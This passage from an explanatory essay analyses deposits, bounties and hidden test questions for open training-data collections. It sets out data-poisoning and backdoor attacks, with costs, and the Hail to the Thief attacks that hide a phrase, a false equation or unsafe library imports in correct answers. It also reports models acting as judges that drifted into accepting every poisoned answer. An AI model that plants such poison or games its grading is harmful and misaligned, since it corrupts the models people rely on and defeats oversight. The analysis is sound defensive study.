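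Returning the deposit for honest mistakes is one way to widen the gap between floor and ceiling. Decred's *Bounty Program Resumes* (2026) sets a $5 deposit for people who report security flaws in that cryptocurrency's software, and they may get it back even for a rejected report if they acted in good faith. Sapien's *Proof of Quality* describes graded penalties in a data-labelling network. An occasional poor task brings a warning, retraining or temporary restrictions, while repeated problems can cost up to 25% of the deposit and fraud can cost all of it.

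In the example above, suppose that 5% of honest items still fail but reviewers return the deposit for four out of five of them. The ceiling rises from $5.50 to $27.50, so a $16 deposit becomes workable even with a check that passes 90% of bad data. This works only if the reviewers can tell mistakes from cheating, because every deposit they return to a cheat raises the floor. Cohen expects arguments about who was "earnest". A smart contract that only compares h(x) with y can't tell the two apart, so a person would have to.

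### Taking the deposit back through a second account

An attacker can easily evade the rule against reporting one's own data by submitting bad data from one account and reporting it from another, which is a Sybil attack. The share formula is meant to limit how much money the attacker can recover this way.

A reporting account with 10 of a collection's 1,000 refunded items can claim 1% of each lost deposit. For a $5.50 deposit, that is 5.5 cents, which is less than the fee for claiming it. Opening more accounts doesn't help, because the formula counts refunded items rather than accounts. A hundred accounts with ten refunded items each can claim the same total as one account with 1,000, but each claim may be too small to be worth making.

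But an attacker can build up refunded items by submitting easy examples that the model already gets right. If other people have 1,000 refunded items, the attacker needs another 1,000 to hold half the total. These would cost $200 in fees at 20 cents each, and the deposits on them would be returned after the wait. The attacker would then recover half of every deposit they lose on bad data, and could claim half of the deposits other people lose, including honest people whose data wrongly failed.

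If s is the attacker's share of all refunded items, each failure costs the attacker (1 − s)d instead of d, ignoring the claim fee. The floor becomes

d > (pg − c) / ((1 − p)(1 − s))

If 30% of bad data passes, a 50% share doubles the floor from $0.57 to $1.14, which is still workable. A 90% share raises it to $5.71, just above the $5.50 ceiling, but reaching that share would take 9,000 refunded items and $1,800 in fees in this example. The formula therefore protects a large, active collection fairly well, but gives very little protection to a new one with a few dozen refunded items. Rejecting near-duplicates would help by making easy examples harder to mass-produce.

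The final deadline is a larger weakness. Once t_a has passed, anyone can take the whole remainder of a deposit, whatever their share of refunded items. As the fee calculation showed, most contributors to a large collection have no reason to claim their shares, so the remainder could be nearly the whole deposit. The creator can claim it first if t_c is shorter than t_a. If the creator has lost interest, or if the two deadlines are the same, the attacker can take the remainder by claiming it from a second account before anyone else does.

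A reader of Cohen's post suggested giving forfeited deposits to charity, which would close this route but also remove the reward for reporting bad data, which is how the scheme pays honest contributors. There may be no perfect forfeiture rule. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025) studies systems in which one deposit guarantees several services, and proves that a particular forfeiture rule prevents one type of multi-account attack but not another.

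### Attackers who can afford to lose

The calculation so far applies to people who submit bad data for profit. Someone who wants to damage or steer the model may accept a loss. With a deposit of $5.50 and a check that passes 90% of bad data, an attacker who submits 100 poisoned items forfeits about ten deposits, or $55, and pays $20 in fees. The attacker also needs enough cash to cover the deposits during the wait, but gets most of it back.

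An attacker pays (c + (1 − p)d) / p on average for each bad item accepted, where p is the chance that a bad item passes the check, d is the deposit, and c is the cost of each attempt apart from the deposit. Getting 250 items accepted, enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoor, would cost about $208 if 90% of bad items passed and about $12,900 if only 10% did. Improving the check raises the attacker's cost far more here than raising the deposit, since doubling the deposit to $11 at a 90% pass rate increases the total to only about $360.

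These figures assume that developers train only on accepted items. In Harris and Waggoner's scheme, the contract trains on every item immediately, so an attacker who wants the live model to learn from 250 items has to send only 250. Even if 90% of them later fail, the attack costs about $1,290, a tenth of the earlier figure. Honest updates may undo some of the damage. Anyone who downloads the dataset later can also leave out the items that failed, so the deposit records are useful even if the deposits deter nobody.

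An attacker who corrupts the model may even make money. Harris notes that correct labels then start to fail the check, so the attacker can report them and claim part of the honest contributors' deposits. The share formula limits these claims if the attacker has few refunded items, but only until the final deadline.

Ford and Böhme (2019), in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, make a more general argument against relying on financial penalties in open systems, mainly with cryptocurrencies in mind. Suppose a system is safe as long as nobody takes actions that lose them money inside it. An outsider can borrow money, bet in another market that the system's value will fall, and then break the system. The attacker loses the deposit but makes a larger profit on the bet. Entry fees and deposits don't prevent this, because the attacker can cover them from that profit.

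They describe their argument as an informal sketch, and it shows that a profitable attack can exist rather than that anyone will carry it out. They acknowledge that such attacks are rarely seen in large systems, probably because of risk and other costs. Few training sets have anything like a share price to bet against, but a company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products can profit from sales instead. If each accepted item is worth $100 to that company, the deposit must exceed $42.57 to deter it, even when only 30% of bad data passes. Honest contributors in the example leave when the deposit reaches $5.50. No deposit is obviously large enough to deter saboteurs like the people behind Poison Fountain.

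Ford and Böhme see two solutions. One is to require verified identities so that courts and police can deal with attackers, which would mean giving up open contribution. The other is to build a system that still works when some participants behave arbitrarily, even at a loss to themselves. For a training set, that would require a check good enough to protect the model without the deposit.

*Crowdsourcing Dilemma* (Naroditskiy, Jennings and colleagues, 2013), a theoretical analysis of competitions between groups of contributors, found that making attacks more expensive did not deter them and led to a worse outcome. Rivals in a contest have a reason to attack each other that contributors to a shared training set mostly lack, so the result may not carry over.

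### Do rising deposits and old versions solve the problem?

Harris and Waggoner recognise that "a wealthy and determined agent" can corrupt a model. They argue that deposits and transaction fees make it expensive to submit large amounts of bad data, and that users can revert to an earlier version of the model if it is corrupted anyway. According to the project's FAQ, would-be spammers will "lose a lot of money".

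That is true of an attacker in a hurry. Take the deposit that is $5.50 after an hour and falls as time passes, and suppose nobody else is submitting. If an attacker spreads n items evenly over T hours, each deposit is $5.50 × n/T, and the total forfeited is

(1 − p) × $5.50 × n² / T

If 90% of bad data passes, an attacker who submits 100 items over ten hours forfeits $550. Spreading them over 100 hours reduces the loss to $55, and spreading them over 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, reduces it to $5.50. The rule makes bursts expensive, as Harris and Waggoner intended, but a patient attacker loses almost nothing. Since a few hundred items can be enough for a backdoor, submitting slowly doesn't hinder the attacker much.

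In a busy collection the attacker can't get such low prices, because other people's submissions keep the deposit high. But honest contributors face the same prices. If they won't pay more than $5.50, they have to wait until an hour has passed since the last update. An attacker can prevent that by submitting an item every half hour, at $11 each. If 90% of the bad data passes, this costs the attacker about $62 a day in forfeited deposits and fees, and it shuts the honest contributors out completely. More of the attacker's items would then pass, since nobody would be submitting corrections. Honest contributors could respond by paying more for a while, but they would then be bidding against the attacker. Harris leaves for future work how much they would have to spend to stop a much richer attacker.

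Going back to an earlier version of the model works better against damage that people can see. The blockchain keeps the model's whole history, so users can return to a version they trust without anyone's permission. Harris recommends testing the model regularly on a hidden test set and going back to a version that was more accurate. This limits what an attacker can achieve by making the model worse.

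Going back to an old model doesn't help with a backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged, like the white square on Khan and Abusaqer's digits, because users would have no reason to go back. If they did find the backdoor, they might not know how far back to go. If an attacker had spread the poison over six weeks, users would have to discard six weeks of honest contributions too. Going back also doesn't return deposits that honest people lost while the model was corrupted.

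Finally, Harris and Waggoner suggest salvaging the good data. The dataset is public, so anyone can clean it, for example by grouping similar items and looking for labels that don't fit, and then train a new model. This grouping should catch many flipped labels, since a hostile review marked "favourable" would stand out among similar reviews. It is less likely to catch a few hundred items that share a trigger, because they may form a consistent group of their own.

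## Can contributors be paid by the measured quality of their data?

A sponsor, such as a company or university, can pay people according to how much their data improves a model, but only if it already has a trustworthy held-out test set. Harris and Waggoner offer this as a second scheme because the refundable deposit pays nothing for good data. The deposit doesn't need a test set, because it relies on whether the model agrees with a label. Collections that send people examples to label can also hide questions with known answers among the rest and pay people according to how well they answer them.

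### Betting that the model will improve

Abernethy and Frongillo (2011) introduced the payment rule in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*. They objected to contests like the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million to the first team to improve Netflix's film-rating predictions by 10%. A team with a 9.9% improvement earned nothing, and one with a 20% improvement would have earned no more than the $1 million. Teams also had a reason to keep their methods secret.

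In their alternative, everyone works on the same model. A participant who changes it is betting that the change will reduce its error on test data that nobody has seen yet. If L is the error and h is the model, the participant's profit is

profit = L(h before) − L(h after)

Suppose the error starts at 0.40 and three people in turn change it to 0.30, 0.35 and 0.20. Their profits are 0.10, −0.05 and 0.15, which add up to 0.20, the total drop in error. The middle figures cancel because each is subtracted in one person's profit and added in the next person's. The sponsor therefore pays only for the overall improvement. If the participants leave the model worse than they found it, they owe the sponsor money, which Abernethy and Frongillo compare to an insurance policy.

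The scheme requires enough collateral to cover the worst possible outcome of each bet, so that people pay their losses. Abernethy and Frongillo realise that this could put people off, and suggest that the sponsor give vouchers to the first few participants.

### The bounty, worked through

Harris and Waggoner adapt the rule so that people submit data and the smart contract trains the model on it. The sponsor puts up a bounty of B units of currency, and each contributor stakes 1 unit. After contributions close, the contract settles the same bets B times. Anyone whose balance falls below 1 drops out, and the contract then compares each remaining contributor's model with that of the previous contributor still in. Multiplying every profit by B would also give contributors a decent reward, but each would have to stake B units to cover a possible loss.

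With a bounty of 100 and the errors given above, the contract settles 100 rounds:

| Contributor | Error before → after | Balance after round 1 | Change in each later round | Final balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 → 0.30 | 1.10 | +0.10 | 11.00 |
| Second | 0.30 → 0.35 | 0.95 | Dropped out | 0.95 |
| Third | 0.35 → 0.20 | 1.15 | +0.10 | 11.05 |

The three of them put in 3 units and take out 23, so the net payout is 20, or 100 times the improvement of 0.20.

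Dropping out stops the second contributor's losses, but their bad data stays in the model and costs the third contributor money. If everyone had staked 100 units and settled once, the second would have lost 5 and the third would have gained 15. Under the repeated rule, the second loses 0.05 and the third gains 10.05, so the third in effect pays for nearly all of the second's damage. If the third had reduced the error only to 0.32, they would have gained 0.03 in the first round, then lost 0.02 a round because the first contributor had achieved 0.30. They would have dropped out with 0.99, a slight loss, despite repairing part of the second's damage.

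This rule blocks an obvious fraud, although it seems unfair. Suppose one account raises the error from 0.30 to 0.80, and the same person's second account brings it back to 0.30. If the contract kept comparing the second account with the damaged model, the repair would earn 0.50 in each of 100 rounds, while the first account would lose 0.50 once. Under the actual rule, the second account earns 0.50 in the first round and nothing afterwards, which only cancels the first account's loss. The contract cannot distinguish an honest repairer from a vandal's second account, so it pays neither for more than one round.

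The small stake also weakens the sponsor's insurance, because nobody can lose more than 1 unit per contribution, however much harm they do. If a fourth contributor raised the error from 0.20 to 0.90, they would lose 0.70 units and drop out. The sponsor's contract would still pay out a net 19.30 units for a model that was now wrong nine times out of ten, because the payout matches the final improvement exactly only if the last contributor stays in. The sponsor could go back to the version before the damage, which is probably good enough when the damage is this visible.

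### Keeping the sponsor honest

The sponsor chooses the test set, so a dishonest sponsor could fill it with wrong labels, contribute matching data under another name, and win back most of the bounty while also taking honest contributors' stakes. To prevent this, Harris and Waggoner have the sponsor divide the test set into 100 equal parts and publish a cryptographic hash of each before anyone contributes. A hash is a short string computed from a file that doesn't reveal the file's contents but lets anyone who later receives the file check that it is the same one.

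The contract then picks ten of the 100 parts of the test set at random, and the sponsor has to reveal them. If they don't match their hashes, the process stops and the sponsor loses the bounty. If they do match, contributors can inspect them and refuse to take part if the labels are wrong. A sponsor who had corrupted 30 parts would have only about a 2% chance of all ten revealed parts being clean, but with 10 corrupted parts the chance rises to 33%. The other 90 parts stay hidden until the end so that contributors can't tailor their data to them. Harris and Waggoner don't say whether contributors get their stakes back if the sponsor never reveals those parts.

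In the worked example, 80 of the 100 units are left over, and the contract keeps them permanently, which Harris and Waggoner call "burning". If the leftover money went back to the sponsor, the sponsor could get good data for free by using a test set that made it look useless. Harris and Waggoner also considered sending the money to a charity chosen in advance, but thought a sponsor could manipulate that too.

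Burning makes the scheme expensive. The sponsor spends 100 units to give contributors 20, and the contributors' share of the bounty can never exceed the model's initial error. If that error is 0.10, at least 90% of the bounty is burned, even if contributors make the model perfect. A sponsor with a good reputation might do better to promise a refund policy that people trust, though this would give up the scheme's main attraction, that nobody has to trust the sponsor.

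### Can a test set measure one person's contribution?

The arithmetic above treats each error figure as exact, but a single example rarely changes a model's score by a measurable amount. On a test set of 1,000 items, the smallest change in the error rate is 0.001, so most single submissions would earn exactly zero. A contributor could gain 0.1 units over 100 rounds because of a single borderline test item, or lose 0.001 units, which would make them drop out after the first round. The rule therefore suits people who submit large batches.

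A network that pays people to help train language models had the same problem. In *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) let anyone with suitable hardware send updates to a 1.2-billion-parameter model. A validator measured the model's error on a sample of text before and after applying a contributor's update. A contributor who kept the same strategy could get very different scores from one round to the next, but rankings within a round were more reliable. Lidin and colleagues therefore combined the rankings into a long-term rating and based payments on that.

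They also had to deal with copying, because contributors could see each other's updates. They assigned each contributor a different portion of the training text and checked whether each update helped more on that portion than on other text. To discourage people from splitting their computers among many accounts, they made payment rise with the square of the score.

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used the same before-and-after measure when training a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The model scored 67.1% on a general-knowledge test, against 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in the usual way on nearly twice as much text. Payment by measured improvement can therefore work in a large open network, but these contributors supplied computing power, and the organisers chose the text. Neither run tested whether the rule can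 sort good data from bad when strangers supply the data.

*Eliciting useful datasets* (Gasquez, 2026) describes a small prototype that does accept data. It keeps the type of model fixed, trains it on the submitted datasets and pays according to the gain on a hidden test set. Gasquez suggests using Shapley values, which average a contribution's gain over every order in which the contributions could have arrived. This would remove the bounty's arbitrary dependence on who submits first. If two people submit the same useful data and it reduces the error by 0.10, the bounty credits the first with 0.10 and the second with nothing, while Shapley values credit each with 0.05. However, averaging also rewards a Sybil attack. If one of them submits the same data again from another account, the credit is split into three equal shares and that person collects two of them.

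### Hidden questions with known answers

When the people running a collection send out examples to be labelled, they can test the labellers instead of the model. They mix in some questions with known answers and pay according to how the labellers do on those. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) worked out how much to pay if labellers can also skip questions and should answer only when their confidence is above some threshold, T.

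Their rule starts with a small reward and multiplies it by 1/T for each hidden question the worker gets right. A skipped question leaves the reward unchanged, and a wrong answer reduces it to zero. With a threshold T of 50% and three hidden questions, the reward starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer, up to 80 cents.

If a worker believes an answer has probability p of being correct, giving it multiplies their expected reward by p/T, where T is the confidence threshold. This raises the expected reward only when p is above T, so workers maximize it by answering those questions and skipping the rest. Because they don't know which questions count toward the reward, they have to treat every question this way.

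Losing everything for one mistake looks unnecessarily harsh, but Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule will do. They ask for only two things. The rule must make it most profitable to answer above the threshold and skip below it, and it must pay the minimum to someone whose attempted answers to the hidden questions are *all* wrong. Take two hidden questions and a minimum payment of zero, and suppose a worker gets the first wrong and skips the second. The only attempted answer is wrong, so the payment is zero. Someone whose confidence in the second answer is exactly T must expect the same from answering it as from skipping it, so

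T × (payment if right) + (1 − T) × (payment if wrong) = 0

Since payments can't be negative, both must be zero. The worker gets nothing even if the second answer is right, and the same argument extends to any number of questions.

The rule pays little for guessing. Someone who answers yes-or-no questions at random has a one in eight chance of getting all three right, and so earns 10 cents on average. A rule that paid a third of the 80 cents for each correct answer would give them 40 cents on average. Skipping every question also earns 10 cents, and Shah and Zhou show that no rule can avoid this payment without spoiling the incentives. The payments for guessing and skipping both shrink quickly as more hidden questions are added.

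More hidden questions also make the rule harder on careful workers. A worker who is right 90% of the time and answers everything has a 27% chance of earning nothing with three hidden questions, and a 65% chance with ten. Large deposits cause a similar problem by driving away honest people whose data sometimes fails. The option to skip questions helps only if workers know which of their answers are doubtful.

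Shah and Zhou tested the rule on Amazon Mechanical Turk in nine tasks, including labelling images and transcribing speech. For each task, they recruited 35 workers under each of three pay rules: ordinary pay per correct answer, double or nothing, and a version of double or nothing that also asked workers how sure they were. The answers workers chose to give were much more accurate under the two new rules, at a similar or lower total cost. When the researchers combined several workers' answers by majority vote, double or nothing usually produced fewer errors, often less than half as many.

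But the ordinary version had no skip button, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the payments from the effect of letting people skip. Shah and Zhou doubt that workers fully understood the rule in such a short time, and don't expect moderate changes in the amounts to matter much. Most of the improvement may have come from the button. If so, a collection that can't afford complicated payments might still get most of the benefit by letting people skip.

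### Questions that people disagree about

Shah and Zhou assume that each question has one correct answer, which isn't true when people rank two chatbot replies. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) looked for pairs on which nearly everyone would agree by picking those where a reward model was most confident. On most of six datasets, the model's choice matched the human label for over 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth.

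They then tested 90 people on Prolific with two kinds of hidden question. Some were these clear-cut pairs, and others gave an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. Passing or failing the clear-cut pairs better predicted how accurately someone labelled everything else. People can easily spot an instruction and follow it without reading the other questions, so a hidden question has to look like an ordinary one.

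Liu and colleagues also found that adding hidden questions may improve a test less than expected. If annotators' effort were fixed, the variance in who passes would fall exponentially with the number of questions, n. But annotators who know the pass mark can respond to a more reliable test by reducing their effort until they only just pass. Under an ideally designed bonus, the variance then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 10 questions to 100 cuts it by a factor of about 4.5.

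Hidden questions are also limited in number, and workers can share information about them. Checco, Bates and Demartini showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* that a colluding group can exploit the small size of the set. In an open collection, one person with many accounts could do this alone.

### Paying people to check an AI that is usually right

Labelling platforms increasingly show workers an AI's answer and ask them to correct it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that paying these workers for accuracy stops being an effective incentive as the AI improves.

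Suppose that checking an answer costs the worker 10 cents' worth of effort and always finds a mistake, and that the worker earns a reward, R, for each correct answer. If the AI is wrong with probability p, checking increases the worker's expected pay by only pR, because the unchecked answer would usually have been right anyway. The reward has to be at least 10 cents divided by p:

| AI is wrong | Reward needed per correct answer |
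|---|---|
| 20% of the time | $0.50 |
| 1% of the time | $10 |
| 0.1% of the time | $100 |

These figures are invented, but Yin and colleagues show that for any payment based only on whether submitted answers are correct, the amount needed to keep people checking grows without limit as p approaches zero. It grows more slowly under some rules than in the table. Their proof covers random spot checks, bonuses for reaching a target and ordinary hidden questions. Under double or nothing, for instance, someone who copies an AI that is right 99% of the time would collect the full 80 cents 97% of the time.

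Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon had earlier found a simpler version of the paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they concluded that a firm might sensibly choose a less reliable AI because the people checking it stay more alert.

Yin and colleagues propose planting mistakes instead. On a small share of tasks, ρ, where the right answer is already known, the system shows a wrong one and pays a bonus, b, to a worker who corrects it. Checking now increases expected pay by ρb, however good the AI is. If 5% of tasks contain a planted mistake, a $2 bonus is enough to cover the 10 cents of effort and costs the sponsor 10 cents a task on average. The planted mistakes need to look natural, so the researchers suggest reusing real ones that people have already corrected.

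Combined with a better choice of which items to label, this approach cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% in simulations with an American election survey and about 70% with a protein dataset. The simulated workers responded to pay exactly as a simple formula predicted, but real people may not. The method also works best when the organizers control the AI, because they can't plant mistakes in a chatbot that workers open in another window. Many of Xu and Malkin's survey participants seem to have used one that way. Organizers could instead ask questions that chatbots get wrong, but Yin and colleagues warn that this may distort the mix of tasks.

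### What the test doesn't measure

Every scheme here depends on somebody already having correct answers. That is reasonable for handwritten digits, where a sponsor could label a few thousand and use them to judge millions, but much harder for conversations. The two WildChat researchers often disagreed about labels, so if one of them wrote the test set, contributors would lose money for agreeing with the other. Liu and colleagues consider it infeasible to grade individual annotators by the finished language model's accuracy, because developers mix data from so many people and AI systems.

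One way around this may be to compare contributors with each other. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) proposes payments under which each person does best by submitting their data truthfully, as long as everyone else is truthful too. An open collection can't rely on that condition, because one attacker may control many of the other accounts.

Even a perfect test set can miss a backdoor, because it measures the model only on the examples it contains. Khan and Abusaqer's white-square backdoor didn't change the model's accuracy when it was in 5% of the images. Under the bounty scheme, an attacker who did this would get the whole stake back and pay only the transaction fee. At 10%, accuracy fell by 0.3 points, so the attacker would lose 0.003 units and drop out.

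An attacker could even make a profit by mixing the poisoned images with useful ones. If the batch reduced the error by 0.01, the contract would pay the attacker 1 unit over 100 rounds for data that also planted the backdoor. Hidden questions have the same weakness, because a labeller can answer everything honestly except the examples that contain the trigger. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their network remains open to malicious contributors whom its scoring doesn't detect. A sponsor could add examples with the trigger to the test set, but would first have to know what the trigger was.

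## Can a reference model tell good submissions from bad?

A reference model can catch many submissions with visible faults, such as a wrong label, gibberish or a false calculation. It is much worse at catching submissions that look fine individually but cause harm together. The people running a collection can compare a submission's label with the model's answer, measure whether adding the submission makes a model less accurate, score how unusual it is, or use a language model to grade it.

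### Comparing the label with the model's answer

In the refundable-deposit scheme, an item passes if the model's answer matches the contributor's label. This check takes very little compute because it runs an existing model once. It suits tasks with a few possible answers, such as "favourable" and "unfavourable". Two good chatbot replies to the same message can differ in every word, so a mismatch there is weak evidence of a bad submission.

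Suppose the model classifies 90% of film reviews correctly. If contributors send typical reviews, 10% of the honestly labeled ones fail the check, and 10% of those whose labels a saboteur has flipped pass it. With a model that is right 70% of the time, both figures rise to 30%.

But contributors don't have to send typical reviews. The model is public, so a saboteur can look for reviews it gets wrong and submit them with the model's wrong labels, which all pass. An honest contributor might look for the same reviews, because correct labels for them would improve the model most. The honest contributor's labels all fail unless the model changes before the refund is due.

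When the model agrees with a label, Harris and Waggoner write that "we now assume" the data is good, but they don't claim that the agreement proves it.

The check can catch some backdoors that a test of overall accuracy misses. A clean model would classify most of Khan and Abusaqer's white-square digits correctly, so the check would reject those digits because their label, "0", doesn't match the model's prediction.

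### When the judge learns from the submissions

That protection disappears once the reference model has learned the backdoor. Khan and Abusaqer's poisoned model classified nearly every marked digit as "0", so if used as the reference model, it would have accepted nearly all marked digits submitted with that label.

Harris and Waggoner's scheme is open to this problem because the contract trains the model on every submission and then uses it to decide refunds. In the earlier film-review example, two mislabelled copies of a hostile review raised the weight of "boring" to 0 and the weight of "bad" to +1. The model now predicts the false label for that review, so the sender can collect both refunds. A review containing only the word "bad" also now scores +1 instead of −1, so a contributor who correctly labelled it "unfavourable" fails the check.

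One honest correction of the original review would lower the weights to −1 and 0, and the model would be right again. The attacker could then reverse the correction by sending another copy. The outcome depends on who submitted last before the refund claim, so an attacker with refunds pending on dozens of similar items could send one more copy and immediately claim them all. A model that changes less with each item would be harder to flip this way.

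Each correction also needs its own deposit, which the contributor loses if the model stays corrupted, so correcting the model is riskiest when it is most corrupted.

### Keeping the judge fixed

A collection can avoid this loop by freezing a copy of the model before accepting any submissions and using that copy for every check. The frozen copy keeps rejecting white-square digits no matter how many are submitted.

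However, a frozen judge keeps making its original mistakes. It rejects exactly those items whose labels disagree with its own answers, and a perceptron changes only when its answer disagrees with the label. If the public model is a perceptron that starts as a copy of the judge and trains only on accepted items, it never changes. A different kind of model could still learn from those items, but it would mostly learn to reproduce the judge's answers.

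A reference model can also become outdated. Harris and Waggoner wanted their model to keep learning partly so that it could recognise new words. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured a similar problem in language models trained to pick the correct one of two answers. They trained these judges on older models' answers to maths problems, then tested them on newer models' answers. The older models solved 17 to 26% of the problems, and the newer ones solved 42 to 50%.

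Judges built with any of three base models and three training methods were less accurate on the newer models' answers. Retraining on newer answers helped, so the drop wasn't only because those answers were harder to judge. The retrained judges still handled the older answers well. Singh and colleagues also found that all the judges did worse on questions that weren't in their training data, which is a concern for a collection that wants new material. If contributors paste in text from the latest chatbots, as many of Xu and Malkin's survey participants seem to have done, a judge that isn't retrained will soon be grading a kind of writing that wasn't in its training data.

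A reasonable compromise is to replace the judge every few months with one trained only on items checked by hand. This takes labour, and it protects the judge only from bad data that the checkers notice.

### Measuring what an item does to the model

A collection can judge an item by whether adding it to some training data makes the resulting model worse, rather than by the item's label. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) called this "reject on negative impact" in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They studied SpamBayes, an email filter that learns from labelled messages which words suggest spam.

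In a "dictionary attack", someone sends spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and blocks legitimate mail. The most effective practical version caused the filter to misclassify 36% of legitimate messages when attack emails made up 1% of 10,000 training emails.

To check a new email, the researchers trained the filter on 20 randomly chosen messages, then trained it again with the new email added. They compared the two filters' mistakes on 50 other messages, repeated the process with five different samples and averaged the results. If the new email clearly increased the number of mistakes, they rejected it.

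They tested this on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven versions of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. On average, each attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cutoff between those figures caught all the attack emails and rejected none of the ordinary spam.

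The method failed against a narrower attack. A company that wants to block a rival's bid can send spam containing the rival's name and products, so that the filter treats the bid as spam when it arrives. Nelson and colleagues couldn't distinguish these emails from ordinary spam, because the damage would appear only in a future message that was not among the 50. A backdoor goes undetected for the same reason if the test set has no examples with the trigger.

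The check can also take ten training runs for each submission, which is manageable for a filter that counts words in 20 emails but impractical for a large language model. Small training sets save time and make the effect of one item visible, but they also exaggerate the effect of harmless ones. Only about 25 of the 50 test messages were legitimate, so an ordinary spam message that made the filter misclassify 4.4 more of them affected over a sixth of the legitimate messages. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) describes the method as effective against data that lowers accuracy, but computationally demanding and unreliable when there are few examples compared with the number of features, such as words.

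Attackers can also make each item less damaging. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) tested the original method and a version that accounted for the attacker's target. The second version caught more, but both missed most of the poisoned items with only a small effect. Lowering the cutoff caught more of them, but it also brings the operator closer to rejecting harmless items, like Nelson and colleagues' ordinary spam.

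Newer methods estimate an item's effect, called its influence score, without retraining. They calculate how the item changes the model's parameters and whether that change would raise or lower the error on some trusted examples. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) used 1,000 clean documents to score the training data of 400-million-parameter text-summarising models in less than an hour on one graphics processor. The model has to train on the suspect data first, so this method is better suited to cleaning a finished collection than to screening items as they arrive.

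Influence scores may not be accurate enough to decide who loses a deposit. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of calculating them by retraining small language models on controlled data. The high-scoring examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question. The scores could still help reviewers choose which submissions to read first.

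### Anomaly scores and language-model graders

An anomaly detector learns what most submissions look like and scores each one by how much it differs from them. It doesn't need correct labels or a test set, and a small model can do this with little compute. It should be good at finding gibberish and text on the wrong subject. But it doesn't distinguish unusual items from bad ones, so it can also reject submissions from honest contributors who hold minority opinions. The operator has to choose a cutoff without knowing how much of the collection is bad.

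A language-model grader reads an item together with written instructions and decides whether to accept it. This usually takes more compute per item, because a large model has to read the whole submission and may have to write out its reasoning. But it can find mistakes in an argument, and the operator can change the rules by editing the instructions. Because the grader reads the contributor's text, a contributor can include wording meant to manipulate it.

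### Faults hidden in correct answers

A language-model grader did quite well at telling good submissions from bad in an experiment in *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025). The paper studies decentralised reinforcement learning, in which several participants train their own models on the same kind of problem. Each model answers maths or programming questions and shares its answers with the others. An automatic rule rewards answers that have the right format and final result, and every participant trains on the whole pool. This is similar to an open collection, except that the contributors submit model outputs.

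One participant in four was malicious. Because the rule didn't examine the working, this participant could send answers that were correct but had something else hidden in them. The researchers tried four attacks, using models with 1.5 billion parameters:

- **A meaningless phrase.** The attacker added "All hail to the thief" to the working. Within about 40 rounds of training, the honest participants' models put it in almost every answer.
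- **A false equation.** The attacker's working stated that 2 + 2 = 5. The honest models repeated this about 90% of the time.
- **An unsafe library.** The attacker's programs loaded outside code that the attacker could control. More than half of the honest models' programs came to do the same.
- **Needless length.** The attacker sent correct but very long answers, and the honest models' answers more than doubled in length.

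One defence checked whether the shared model could plausibly have generated each answer, rejecting any answer with a token that was not among the model's 50 most likely at that point. This stopped the phrase and the unsafe library with little computation. It didn't stop the long answers, which the model had generated, or the false equation, probably because "5" is among the 50 most likely tokens after "2 + 2 =". The check works only if all participants have identical models, so it would be useless for text that people write themselves.

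The other defence was a separate grader with 14 billion parameters, instructed to check every step and reject any answer with an error or an irrelevant remark. It completely stopped the phrase and the unsafe library. The false equation spread for about 50 rounds, and then the honest models unlearned it. The grader didn't stop the long answers, for which Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit.

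They also measured how often different graders accepted the attacker's maths answers and good honest ones:

| Grader | False equation accepted | Phrase accepted | Honest answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, writes out its reasoning | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| 14 billion, gives only a verdict | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion, writes out its reasoning | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 32 billion, writes out its reasoning | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

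The most effective grader against the phrase rejected a quarter of the honest answers, even though these were model solutions from a standard set of maths problems. That loss might be acceptable when a quarter of the submissions are malicious. Out of 300 honest answers and 100 with the phrase, the grader would accept about 224 honest ones and four bad ones, reducing the bad share from 25% to under 2%. A bigger grader wasn't safer, since the largest one accepted 37% of the answers with the phrase. Blagoev and colleagues think that larger models may focus on the task and ignore unrelated additions.

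These conditions favoured the grader. Each step of a maths solution is either right or wrong, and the instructions prohibited the kind of material the attackers were adding. The attackers also didn't try to get around the defences, although Blagoev and colleagues warn that someone could write an answer designed to manipulate the grader. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways its developers don't want.

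Blagoev and colleagues also tried letting the models in training judge the answers themselves, instead of using a separate grader. At first, the models mostly wrote gibberish instead of a verdict. In every experiment, they eventually answered only "yes" and accepted all the poisoned answers. The training rewarded them for solving problems but never for giving a correct verdict, and accepting everything brought in more high-scoring answers. So a judge that trains on the submissions can fail even if nobody tries to corrupt its verdicts.

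### Poison that contains no mistakes

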